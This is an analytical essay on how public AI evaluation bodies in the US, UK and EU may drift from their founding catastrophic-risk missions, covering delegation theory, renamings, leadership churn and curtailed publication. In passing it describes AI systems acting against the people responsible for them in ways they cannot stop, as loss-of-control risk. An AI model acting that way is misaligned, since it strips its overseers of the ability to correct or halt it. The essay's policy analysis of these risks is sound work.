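# Mission drift in public institutions created to manage AI risk

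## What mission drift is, and which public bodies manage AI risk

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from the purpose its founders gave it. The textbook case is a microfinance lender that opens to serve the very poor, finds that larger loans to better-off customers cost less to administer, and ten years later has hardly any very poor customers left, although nobody at any board meeting proposed dropping them. Public bodies drift too. Most have a mandate, a written statement of what the body must and may do, which may be in a statute, a decree or just a ministerial paper. A body's work can drift even if the wording of its mandate never changes.

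Since late 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up an AI evaluation body, meaning a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

In November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a new AI institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory (*At the Direction of President Biden...*, 2023). The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

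The British AI Security Institute also dates from November 2023. It took over the safety research of an earlier taskforce, while policy officials kept the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister moved it to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

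The European AI Office, which the European Commission created internally in early 2024, is a regulator as well as a tester. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules.

None of these bodies is more than about three years old. President Trump announced another, the White House "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

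### Where to look for drift

Mission drift can appear in an institution's written mandate, in how it uses its staff and money, and in which findings reach decision-makers. Each can change without the others, so an observer who watches only one will fairly often misjudge whether the institution has drifted.

Mandates are the easiest place to check for drift. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper of 2023, states the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The new wording mentions governments instead of humanity, which might reflect a narrower purpose or tidier drafting. The American wording changed much more. The Commerce Department founded its institute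 to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current official page, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and lists among its tasks guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

An institution's stated priorities may not match how it uses its staff and money. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not mention testing for catastrophic abilities, but later slides describe evaluations of what models can do in cyber, chemical and biological domains,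 and experiments on how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. More recently, NIST put out for comment a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its user. So a good deal of the 2023 work seems to have survived, though it was described differently in 2025. A breakdown of staff and spending by activity would settle the question, but the slides do not include one.

A body can keep its mandate, run the right tests, and still fail at its purpose because its findings don't reach the right people. The American centre chairs a taskforce of agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, and passes results to officials who work on national security. It also shares results confidentially with developers so that they can improve their safeguards. The British institute has at least one publicly visible channel to the prime minister. It wrote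 to him on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Outsiders can notice if published letters stop, but not if officials stop reading confidential ones, so drift could go unnoticed longest in the flow of findings.

### Drift and redirection

Redirection is an open change to a body's purpose or priorities by a government with the authority to make it. An elected government does nothing improper by redirecting an agency, since changing what the last government was doing is a large part of what elections are for. Unlike quieter kinds of change, redirection has a date, a minister who answers for it, and an audience that can object.

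The two ideas still overlap, because redirection is one way of producing the result that "drift" describes. If a government openly gives a body new work and nobody is left to pursue the founding purpose, the body has departed from that purpose, even if the change was lawful. Some people prefer to keep the word "drift" for changes that nobody authorised. The choice of word matters little as long as it is clear who made the change and whether anyone still does the old job.

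A deeper disagreement is over whether the British institute's mission changed when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset". Ten days later the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, which makes it sound as if only the name had changed. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported two opposing views. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start, while Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, saw a pivot away from safety and towards national security. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* gave a third view, that the institute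 had left its original mandate, since the government had ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Whether dropping bias counts as mission drift depends on the institute's original purpose. The change removed peripheral work if the institute was founded to prevent mass-casualty events, but part of its mission if it was founded to protect the public from advanced AI in general. The founding language about surprise and humanity is broad enough to support either reading, so examining the institute's present work cannot settle the question.

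In the American case, the dispute is about whether to judge the centre by its mandate or by its work. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, said it had had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, while administration officials said the new name reflected a shift of focus towards innovation and standards. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, welcomed the renamed centre because it would continue to evaluate models for security risks. The centre had drifted a long way if judged by its mandate, but not very far if judged by the tests it was running in early 2026. Its work may hold steady, or it may follow the mandate after a year or two of hiring and budgeting.

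People criticize mission drift only when the original problem remains. Germany's state-owned bank KfW opened in 1948 to finance postwar reconstruction and now lends for home insulation and small businesses. By the definition above, it has left its founding purpose, but hardly anyone complains because the reconstruction is finished.

### What a catastrophic-risk mandate covers

A catastrophic-risk mandate is a duty to reduce the chance that AI causes mass casualties, large-scale damage or loss of human control. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them in ways those people cannot stop.

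Governments have been more willing to put in writing the danger of people misusing AI than the danger from AI systems themselves. The UK government did say, in a ministerial statement to Parliament in February 2025, that risks might come from "the models themselves" and that the renamed institute would be critical to dealing with them. The American mandate directs the centre to "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not listed, although "such as" leaves room for it. The word "demonstrable" is probably the more important limit, because a risk can be demonstrated only once it has appeared in a test or an incident, and preventing catastrophe largely means looking for risks that have not appeared yet.

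None of the three bodies is formally responsible for all of the work of managing AI risk. The British institute must inform governments and develop and test mitigations. The American one measures and coordinates. The European office can enforce rules, but those rules cover much besides catastrophe. Part of the gap between what the public may think these bodies do and what they actually do has existed since they were founded, so that part is not mission drift.

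Four features make such a mandate hard to keep even for officials who want to keep it.

The events these bodies guard against are rare. A food-safety agency deals with an outbreak every few weeks, and each one helps justify its budget. A body that guards against AI-assisted pandemics may go decades without one, while other priorities have constituencies pushing for them.

Success is also hard to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluation body cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of having no catastrophe in ten years then rises from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent, an improvement worth an enormous amount of money. But ten years without a catastrophe were likely either way. A treasury official who began by thinking it equally likely that the body achieved this reduction or had no effect should be only about 53 per cent confident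 in the reduction after ten such years. Officials therefore get little evidence that the body works, though they see its cost in every budget.

A mandate that assumes only a few companies control access to the most dangerous AI abilities will become outdated as the technology changes, and the time this takes seems to be getting shorter. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

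Finally, a handful of firms hold the knowledge that evaluators need. An evaluator needs the model itself, preferably before release, and often needs the developer's permission to attack its safeguards. The American centre gets both through agreements in which developers waive their terms of service so that its staff can probe for weaknesses. This access is voluntary, and developers can withdraw it. The British institute temporarily lost access to new models in September 2026, although its mandate, staff and budget had not changed. The White House had reportedly asked the leading labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access was restored (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

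### Sovereign funds and development banks as a comparison

Three years is too short a record to show how well these bodies will keep to their missions, so evidence has to come from older institutions with a similar problem. Sovereign wealth funds and development banks are two of the better candidates.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Many of them save revenue from oil or minerals, which will run out, for later generations. Kuwait's dates from 1953, and Norway's parliament created its fund by a law of 1990. A development bank is a publicly owned lender whose job is to finance projects that private lenders neglect, such as a railway that will take thirty years to pay for itself. Examples include KfW and Brazil's BNDES, which was founded in 1952.

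Like an AI evaluation body, these institutions have long horizons. The people who will benefit from a fund in 2060 do not vote today, and neither do the people a catastrophe in 2040 would kill. The institutions also serve a public purpose, so no share price falls when they start failing at it. And each controls something that powerful people want. A fund has money, a bank has cheap credit, and an evaluator has early access to unreleased models, knowledge of their weaknesses, and the power to say on a government's behalf that a product is safe enough to sell.

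The comparison between funds and AI evaluators has limits. A fund owns the money it guards, and an oil company cannot ask for its taxes back once the state has banked them, whereas an evaluator works mostly with what companies lend it. A raid on a fund will also show in its accounts sooner or later, but a test that nobody ran leaves no record. For both reasons, the history of funds probably makes drift look slower and easier to spot than it would be in an evaluation body. Theft is less of a risk for an evaluator, which has little that a corrupt official can move to a private account, although advance knowledge of a model's flaws could be worth a lot to a trader or a hostile government. Safety regulators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power are closer to evaluators in that they also depend on information that companies hold.

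The other limit is that writers pick notorious funds and banks because they went wrong. These cases can show step by step how drift happens, but not how common it is. Five ruined institutions would be an alarming record out of ten, but a rather good one out of five hundred. The cases also over-represent theft, because slow neglect seldom makes the news. Estimates of frequency have to come from studies of whole populations of banks, funds or agencies, including those that never had a scandal.

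In that longer record, public bodies have drifted from their purposes for several reasons. Successors undid what the founders had promised, new governments redirected the bodies, and politicians spent money meant for the long term on immediate needs. Borrowers and patrons captured some bodies, insiders stole from others, and some came to depend on those they judged. In other cases, a second duty crowded out work whose results nobody could see, or the technology developed beyond what the mandate covered.

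## Why founders cannot bind their successors

Drift begins with delegation. Legislators who want clean air leave the measuring of smoke to officials, who soon know more about it than the legislators do and may want something else. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, surveyed the research on delegation and found that most modern work starts from these two premises, unequal knowledge and differing aims. If either were absent, most of the trouble would disappear, because officials who wanted exactly what the legislators want would need no watching, and legislators who knew as much as the officials could spot a departure and punish it.

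Early scholars assumed that officials wanted bigger budgets and wider powers, but the evidence is mixed, and some agencies have turned power down. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. So the officials of a safety body may well drift towards doing too little.

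### Drift by officials

Bureaucratic drift happens when a body's own officials move policy away from the aims of the enacting coalition, the politicians and groups whose agreement created the body. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why politicians often can't correct this drift by passing another law.

Their argument is easiest to follow in one dimension, though they used two. On a scale of strictness, 0 means no safety duties on AI developers and 10 means very strict ones. The House of Representatives prefers 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and each likes a policy less the further it is from that point. A new law needs the approval of all three (ignoring the rare case where Congress overrides a veto). Suppose they have created an agency to carry out a policy of 7. The House would have preferred no duties at all to 7, so the president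 must have won its vote with a concession on something else.

Now the agency's officials, who find strictness tiresome, let policy slide from 7 to 3. The president is furious, because policy was 1 point from the president's preferred level and is now 5 points from it. But policy is now closer to what the House and Senate prefer. It was 5 points from the House's preferred level and 3 from the Senate's, and is now 1 point from each, so neither will vote to restore 7. Any policy between 2 and 8 is safe from new legislation in the same way, since making it stricter hurts the House and making it looser hurts the president. Better monitoring would not help, because the law would stay the same even if all three saw the slide happen.

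If the officials let policy fall outside that range, they can expect only a partial correction. If policy fell to 1, everyone would want to raise it, but the House would accept nothing above 3, because 3 is as far from its ideal as 1 is. Policy could return to the original 7 only if somebody could offer the House another concession.

McCubbins and colleagues thought that American air pollution law was a real case of this, with judges in the role of the officials. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, courts required the EPA to stop air that was already clean from getting significantly worse, which arguably nobody in the coalition had expected. By then, too many of those who had to agree to any change in the law preferred the courts' version, or parts of it, to the original deal, so Congress could not restore that deal. It could still control how the EPA made its next decisions,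 and in 1977 it rewrote the agency's rule-making procedures.

That was also their general remedy. If politicians cannot undo an agency's decision afterwards, they should make it hard for the agency to act by surprise. An agency that must announce a planned rule, invite comments, hold a hearing and publish its evidence can only change policy slowly. The groups that the law was meant to help can raise the alarm, and the coalition that passed it can step in while the old policy still stands. The burden of proof matters too. American law at the time required a drug's maker to prove the drug safe before selling it, but required the regulator to prove a chemical dangerous, so the same officials with the same evidence could easily have banned a drug and allowed a chemical.

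The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the argument for it. Gersen cites Balla's 1998 study of the federal agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. When the agency asked for comments on a new payment system, it responded more to the physicians who expected to lose fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Procedures also bind an agency only where it has to use them and judges enforce that requirement. American agencies can usually choose how to announce a policy, and courts have struggled for decades to say when they can't.

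Relying on affected groups to raise the alarm has a further problem when a body's mandate is catastrophic risk, because hardly anyone will raise it. Patients and people with asthma have associations, but future victims of an AI catastrophe do not know who they are. A few advocacy groups speak for them, but developers will notice that the body has become too strict much sooner than anyone else will notice that it has become too lax. McCubbins and colleagues were not troubled by policy changing once the group it favoured had withered away, since by then politicians had no one to answer to. With catastrophic AI risk, the group that the policy favours may never have formed.

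### Drift by later politicians

Coalitional drift happens when later politicians steer a public body away from what the coalition that created it wanted. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle treated it as a separate danger in a commentary that the *Virginia Law Review* printed with the article by McCubbins and colleagues.

In another case on the same line, the officials have stayed faithful to the mission and still act at 7. An election replaces the president at 8 with one at 1, while the House stays at 2 and the Senate at 4. The safe range now runs from 1 to 4, so the agency is outside it. All three would prefer a cut to 4 over the current 7, including the Senate, the agency's closest remaining ally. The Senate would accept a cut as deep as 1 rather than leave the agency at 7. A new law will therefore land somewhere between 1 and 4, depending on who bargains best.

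| Who must agree to a new law | Safe range | Agency still at 7 | Agency that slid to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 2, Senate 4, president 8 | 2 to 8 | Safe | Safe |
| President 1, House 2, Senate 4 | 1 to 4 | Faces a cut to between 1 and 4 | Safe |
| President 1, House 2, Senate 8 | 1 to 8 | Safe | Safe |

In the middle row, perversely, the agency that kept to its founders' aims gets cut, while the one that had already drifted from them is left alone. Officials at a strict agency who read the polls may ease off to 4 before anyone makes them, and then the change will not appear in any law.

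In the bottom row the same president takes office but the Senate has become strict, and 7 survives. One supporter is enough if a new law needs that supporter's consent. A statute therefore protects a body less in a country where a single party usually controls the whole lawmaking process. In Britain a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can generally pass its laws, so the safe range may be no wider than the range of views within the governing party.

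Founders and their supporters can see this coming. Horn's *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) treats a new agency as one side of an exchange in which politicians get support now and their supporters get benefits over many years. Supporters will offer less for a benefit that the next legislature can cancel, so legislators try to make it last. They do this by insulating the agency through legal and financial arrangements that make it hard for politicians to control. Typical devices are a board instead of a single head, seats for both parties, fixed terms, and a rule that the president may not dismiss members without good cause. Gersen reports Volden's finding that American state legislators use insulated boards more when they are less certain who will be in power next.

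Protecting commissioners from dismissal seems to help less than its designers hope, because commissioners still need Congress to approve their budget each year. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both have this protection, and both reduced regulation immediately after Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, according to research that Gersen cites. An earlier study found the Federal Trade Commission surprisingly sensitive to changes in the membership of the congressional committee that oversaw it.

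### The price of each protection

Protecting an institution's mission from its own officials conflicts with protecting it from later politicians. To keep officials in line, a government wants a head it can dismiss, a budget it renews every year and regular reports to a minister, but the next government inherits all of these controls.

Whether founders should insulate an institution or keep close control of it depends partly on how often their opponents will govern. Suppose, as an invented example, that the founders want policy at 7 and their opponents would put it at 2. Under close control, policy stays at 7 while the founders govern and falls to 2 when their opponents do. If the founders insulate the body instead, its officials drift to 5 whoever governs, which is 2 points from what the founders want. If the opponents govern half the time, close control leaves policy an average of 2.5 points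 away, so insulation is better for the founders. If the opponents govern only one year in five, the average is 1 point, and close control is better. The two options are equal when the opponents govern 40 per cent of the time.

A government confident of re-election therefore has the least reason to insulate the bodies it creates. If it loses, those bodies have no protection.

Giving up control sometimes brings an immediate benefit. In the United States, the president picks an agency's head and Congress provides its money, so Congress tends to underfund an agency whose head it distrusts. Gersen describes models in which a president who accepts limits on dismissing officials can credibly promise that the agency will be moderate, and Congress then gives it more money.

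Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, later called shielding policy from politics a doomed strategy, because elected politicians need to respond to voters and will find a way around any protection. He preferred to make use of their ambition, and illustrated this with a parable. An old farmer is tempted to eat his goose that lays golden eggs, since he won't live to enjoy many more eggs. But he needs his eldest son's help to kill it, and the son, who expects to inherit the farm, refuses. Shepsle's advice was to make senior people with short futures depend on junior people with long ones. This is appealing, but it works only while the juniors expect to benefit from the institution's future. A young researcher at an AI evaluation body who expects to be working for a developer in three years has much less reason to protect that body.

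### Weaknesses that opponents write in

Terry Moe, an American political scientist, thought it too generous to assume, as this section has so far, that founders agree on what they want to build. His essay "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) starts with interest groups that disagree over whether to create an agency, and the groups that lose still have a say in its design. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the essay, quotes its opening claim that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective."

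Moe thought that the political winners who create an agency cause some of its weaknesses themselves. They know that they will not always be in power, so they write rigid rules, insist on professional staff who resist interference, and push decisions into court-like procedures. These measures slow the agency down, but they will also slow an opponent who takes control of it. In exchange for their votes, the losers ask for political appointees at the top, rights to appeal and delay, and a duty to justify each decision with an "objective" assessment of its consequences. Presidents then add structures of their own so that they can direct the agency. One of Moe's cases was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American regulator of workplace safety. Trade unions, worried about the future, burdened it with awkward devices to force it to act, and business lobbyists got its powers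 scattered among several bodies. He also believed that the first choices about an agency's structure usually outlast later ones, so its early handicaps persist.

This makes procedures hard to judge from the outside. A compulsory comment period could be there to warn the enacting coalition when the agency strays, as McCubbins and colleagues thought, or because opponents wanted to slow the agency down, or both. The best clue is probably who asked for it. If developers lobbied for a rule that an evaluator must get their consent before publishing a test result, protecting trade secrets might be a decent justification. But the rule would also let the companies under test suppress bad news from the first day, so the evaluator could fail its purpose without ever having drifted.

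### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A government can break a founding promise even if the same people stay in office, want the same things and understand the consequences perfectly. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic demonstration. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but includes a step that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it.

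The simplest example in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and no dams would be needed. But once the houses are up, the government's best choice is to protect them. Builders can work this out in advance, so they build there anyway, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, a promise of protection encourages people to work on it. Once it exists, letting anyone copy it would benefit everyone except the inventor and future inventors, who would have less reason to expect protection.

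Suppose a government announces that it will block any AI model that fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, so that developers will pay for safeguards early. Then a finished model fails the test. It cost billions, a foreign rival is about to release something similar, and the minister's advisers suggest allowing the model's release with a warning and a promise to fix the problem. That may be the best choice left by then. But developers foresaw it when they set their safety budgets, so the announcement gave them less reason to invest in safeguards.

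How much this matters depends on how much a developer stands to lose. Suppose safeguards cost the developer $100 million and a blocked model would lose it $2 billion. The developer will pay for the safeguards if it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the government will block the model, so even a shaky promise can be enough. If the government would only impose a short delay, costing the developer $200 million, the developer has to believe that the government is more likely than not to keep its word. Governments will find short delays easier to impose, but short delays also give companies less reason to add safeguards.

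Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should bind themselves with rules instead of doing what looks best at each moment. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem for as long as nobody repeals it. In some cases, a repeal needs only one person's agreement.

### An office without a statute

Howell and Lewis (2002) pointed out that American presidents who cannot persuade Congress to create an agency often create one on their own. Suppose the strict president at 8 had failed to win over the House. The president could have set up an office to act at 8 by executive order, without making any concessions. But the next president, at 1, could move it to 1 with another order. Even a strict Senate could not stop this, because doing so would require a new law, which the president would veto. The safe range therefore shrinks to whatever the current president wants.

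The rest of the theory changes as well:

- Drift by officials becomes easier to correct, since a president who notices it can dismiss the head of the office the same day. Noticing it is still the hard part.
- Procedures offer little protection, because the American rules on notice and comment apply when an agency makes binding rules. An office that runs tests and gives advice mostly doesn't make any.
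- Moe's opponents had no chance to write in weaknesses, so the design may be cleaner. But the winners did not have to bargain for it either, and a group that paid nothing for an agency is less likely to fight for it.
- Doing nothing no longer protects the body. Deadlock keeps a statute on the books, while an office that lives on its parent department's money needs somebody to find that money every year.

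The American and British AI institutes are close to this second model. The European AI Office is a mixture, because the European Commission set up the office itself but can't change the AI Act without the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission could still move the office's staff to other work.

An office without a statute will not necessarily drift quickly. The American centre's tests survived the change of president, but probably because the new administration wanted them too, so their survival is poor evidence of how the centre would fare under a president who did not want them.

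## Redirection by a new government: the US and UK AI institutes

A government that dislikes an office it inherited can usually redirect it instead of closing it, by changing its name, mission statement, director, staff, reporting line, publications or budget. These changes draw much less attention than closure, which brings an announcement, redundancies and a few days of bad headlines, and may prompt questions about who will do the work.

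Since 2025 the Trump administration has changed the American AI institute in most of these ways. British ministers have changed theirs in fewer ways, and mostly by public announcement.

| Date | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute takes over a taskforce's safety research |
| February 2025 | Has no part in the Paris AI summit | Becomes the AI Security Institute and drops bias and free speech |
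| June 2025 | Becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | |
| December 2025 | | Publishes its first report on trends in AI abilities |
| April 2026 | New director loses the job within days; Chris Fall takes over | |
| June 2026 | Reported order to stop publishing on what models can do | |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns; the head of NIST becomes acting director | Moves from the science department to the Cabinet Office |
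| September 2026 | Federal government replaces the term "artificial intelligence"; the centre's third name follows | Loses access to new models for 17 days |
| November 2026 | Former officials describe informal reporting to the White House | Warns the prime minister about AI that improves itself |

### Three names in three years

In its first renaming of the American institute, the administration planned in May 2025 to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Someone who had seen an early draft of the press release told Axios that the centre would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. The name that the Commerce Department announced in June omitted the word "Safety". The administration seems to have decided fairly early to keep most of the work, while still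 debating whether to keep that word.

An office's name can still affect its work in the long run. A biologist who wants to prevent engineered pandemics might not think of applying to a centre for standards and innovation, and an official there may find it awkward to ask for money to study loss of control. Both effects would take years to appear, so the centre's work in 2026 can't rule them out.

The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is much weaker evidence of redirection because it was part of a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The next day NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was already titled *Super intelligence*. "Innovation" now comes before "Standards"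 in the centre's name, but that order was necessary to form the acronym.

### Directors, staff and money

In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the centre and dismissed that person within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, then took the job but resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director while keeping his existing job. A department official said that Fall's appointment had always been interim and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when the Associated Press published an investigation by Garance Burke (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

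An acting director can keep existing tests running. But Raman also has a national measurement laboratory to manage, and an acting head has little standing to start a three-year research programme, fight for a bigger budget or turn down a request from the White House. Slow appointments are common in Washington, and Raman was reportedly assessing candidates in July, so the vacancy need not reflect a plan to weaken the centre. But it has much the same effect on the work whether or not anyone intended it, and anyone considering the job knows how quickly a predecessor lost it.

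The centre has also lost staff. That alone is weak evidence of redirection, since people leave small research teams for many reasons and AI developers pay far better. In early 2025 the centre had narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and threatened cuts tend to make people look for other work even if they never happen.

Money is the clearest limit on the American centre, which gets $10 million a year. According to ABC News, that is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British figure at roughly $80 million. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an assumed but plausible figure), the whole American budget pays for 33 people and no computers. A government can weaken a testing body without cutting its budget, by holding it constant while developers release more models, each of which takes longer to test because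 it can do more.

Axios suggested in 2025 that the resources the administration gave NIST would show how much it cared about AI safety. By that measure, it has not cared much so far. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Publication and the line to the White House

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. That month the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but kept the document private (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety).

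There is a decent argument for some secrecy, since a government report ranking models by how well they find software flaws would help an attacker choose one. But the British institute published its findings on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, so its staff evidently thought they could release such results safely. The American centre could presumably do the same, or publish after a delay. Publishing nothing also stops outside scientists from finding mistakes in the tests, and there are bound to be some because AI evaluation is a young field.

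Burke drew a comparison with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage and publishes the data, so a carmaker whose model does badly has to worry about its customers as well as the regulator. When an AI model does badly in a confidential test, its developer has only the government to worry about, and the centre cannot order the developer to do anything.

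On 19 August 2026 the Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, issued a new scientific integrity policy covering all its agencies. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version omits earlier commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, as well as a provision for independent review of methods and facilities. In another letter, Senator Wyden's office (2026) objected that the department had removed an explicit ban on political interference, and listed NIST among the agencies whose data the public relies on.

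The senators were thinking mainly of the census and economic statistics. The AI centre's reports had stopped about two months earlier, so the new policy cannot be the cause. But the policy leaves a scientist at the centre who wants to object to the suppression of a finding with one fewer rule to cite.

The evidence is thinner for the last change, which was to the centre's reporting line. Two former officials, who asked Burke not to name them because they feared repercussions for current staff, said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that Burke did not identify. Trump had just announced his Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but nothing public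 links the centre's staff to it. The White House did not answer Burke's specific questions about the centre.

The informality is worrying because a formal transfer would produce a document, a date and a named superior. Under an informal arrangement, NIST's director still answers for the centre's findings, but somebody in the White House may have a say in them. If a paragraph about a model's biological abilities disappeared from a draft, Congress would have trouble finding out who had asked for the change. Critics told ABC News they feared that officials might mute or alter findings to please the technology industry, though so far nobody has produced an example.

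### What the American centre kept doing

Testing continued throughout, and the centre's access to models grew, which suggests the government was not trying to shut it down. The institute's first agreements, in 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American government early access to unreleased models, as DIGITIMES reported at the time. An executive order also asks developers to submit new models for review, though only voluntarily, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

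The most likely explanation for both sets of facts is that the administration wants to know what the models can do but does not want the results made public. Whether this counts as mission drift depends on how much openness belonged to the founding purpose. Some did, since under President Biden leading companies had promised "safe, secure, and transparent development" and were to share the details of their models with the centre. A centre that tests more models and tells the public nothing has kept the larger part of its original job but dropped the part that let outsiders check its work.

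Some people welcome the move towards the White House because closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This argument deserves more respect than it usually gets, since a unit in a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department can easily find a serious danger that nobody with power hears about. The British institute moved to the centre of government in July 2026, and four months later its warning about AI reached the prime minister and then Parliament.

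The British experience only partly supports the American arrangement, though. The British institute gained prominence and remained open. Ministers announced the move and the institute kept publishing, so the public could compare what its directors had written with what the prime minister did about it. The American centre may gain influence from its new arrangement, but without publication nobody outside could tell whether it was influencing the White House or the White House was influencing it.

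### From Safety to Security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but added that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without mitigating its risks. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the new name as part of a strategy of falling into line with Trump.

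The official account was slightly contradictory. The press release that spoke of a "reset", the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Some of it plainly did:

- The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, which would look at fraud and at the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.
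- It began working more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.
- Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.
- It stopped working on bias and freedom of speech.

Bias had been part of the UK institute's work, though a secondary part. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had asked it to study harms to society as well as weapons. Meyer pointed out that it had invited grant applications on such harms, including how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

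Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw a pivot towards national security. He did not object to the security work, and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he complained, in comments quoted by UKAuthority, that the government had explicitly cut bias from the UK AI institute's scope after promising to tackle such harms through it, and that it was unclear whether the government still had any plan to address them.

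In his letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. But neither programme was set up to test the most advanced models for bias before release.

The government justified the narrowing by saying the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever". This argument is stronger than it sounds, because specialists who can judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon are scarce, and testing for bias takes time away from that work. Britain's equality and data protection regulators also watch for bias, while very few organisations anywhere can test an unreleased model for dangerous biological knowledge. A body that avoids partisan subjects also gives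 the next government fewer reasons to attack it. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) noted that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan issue.

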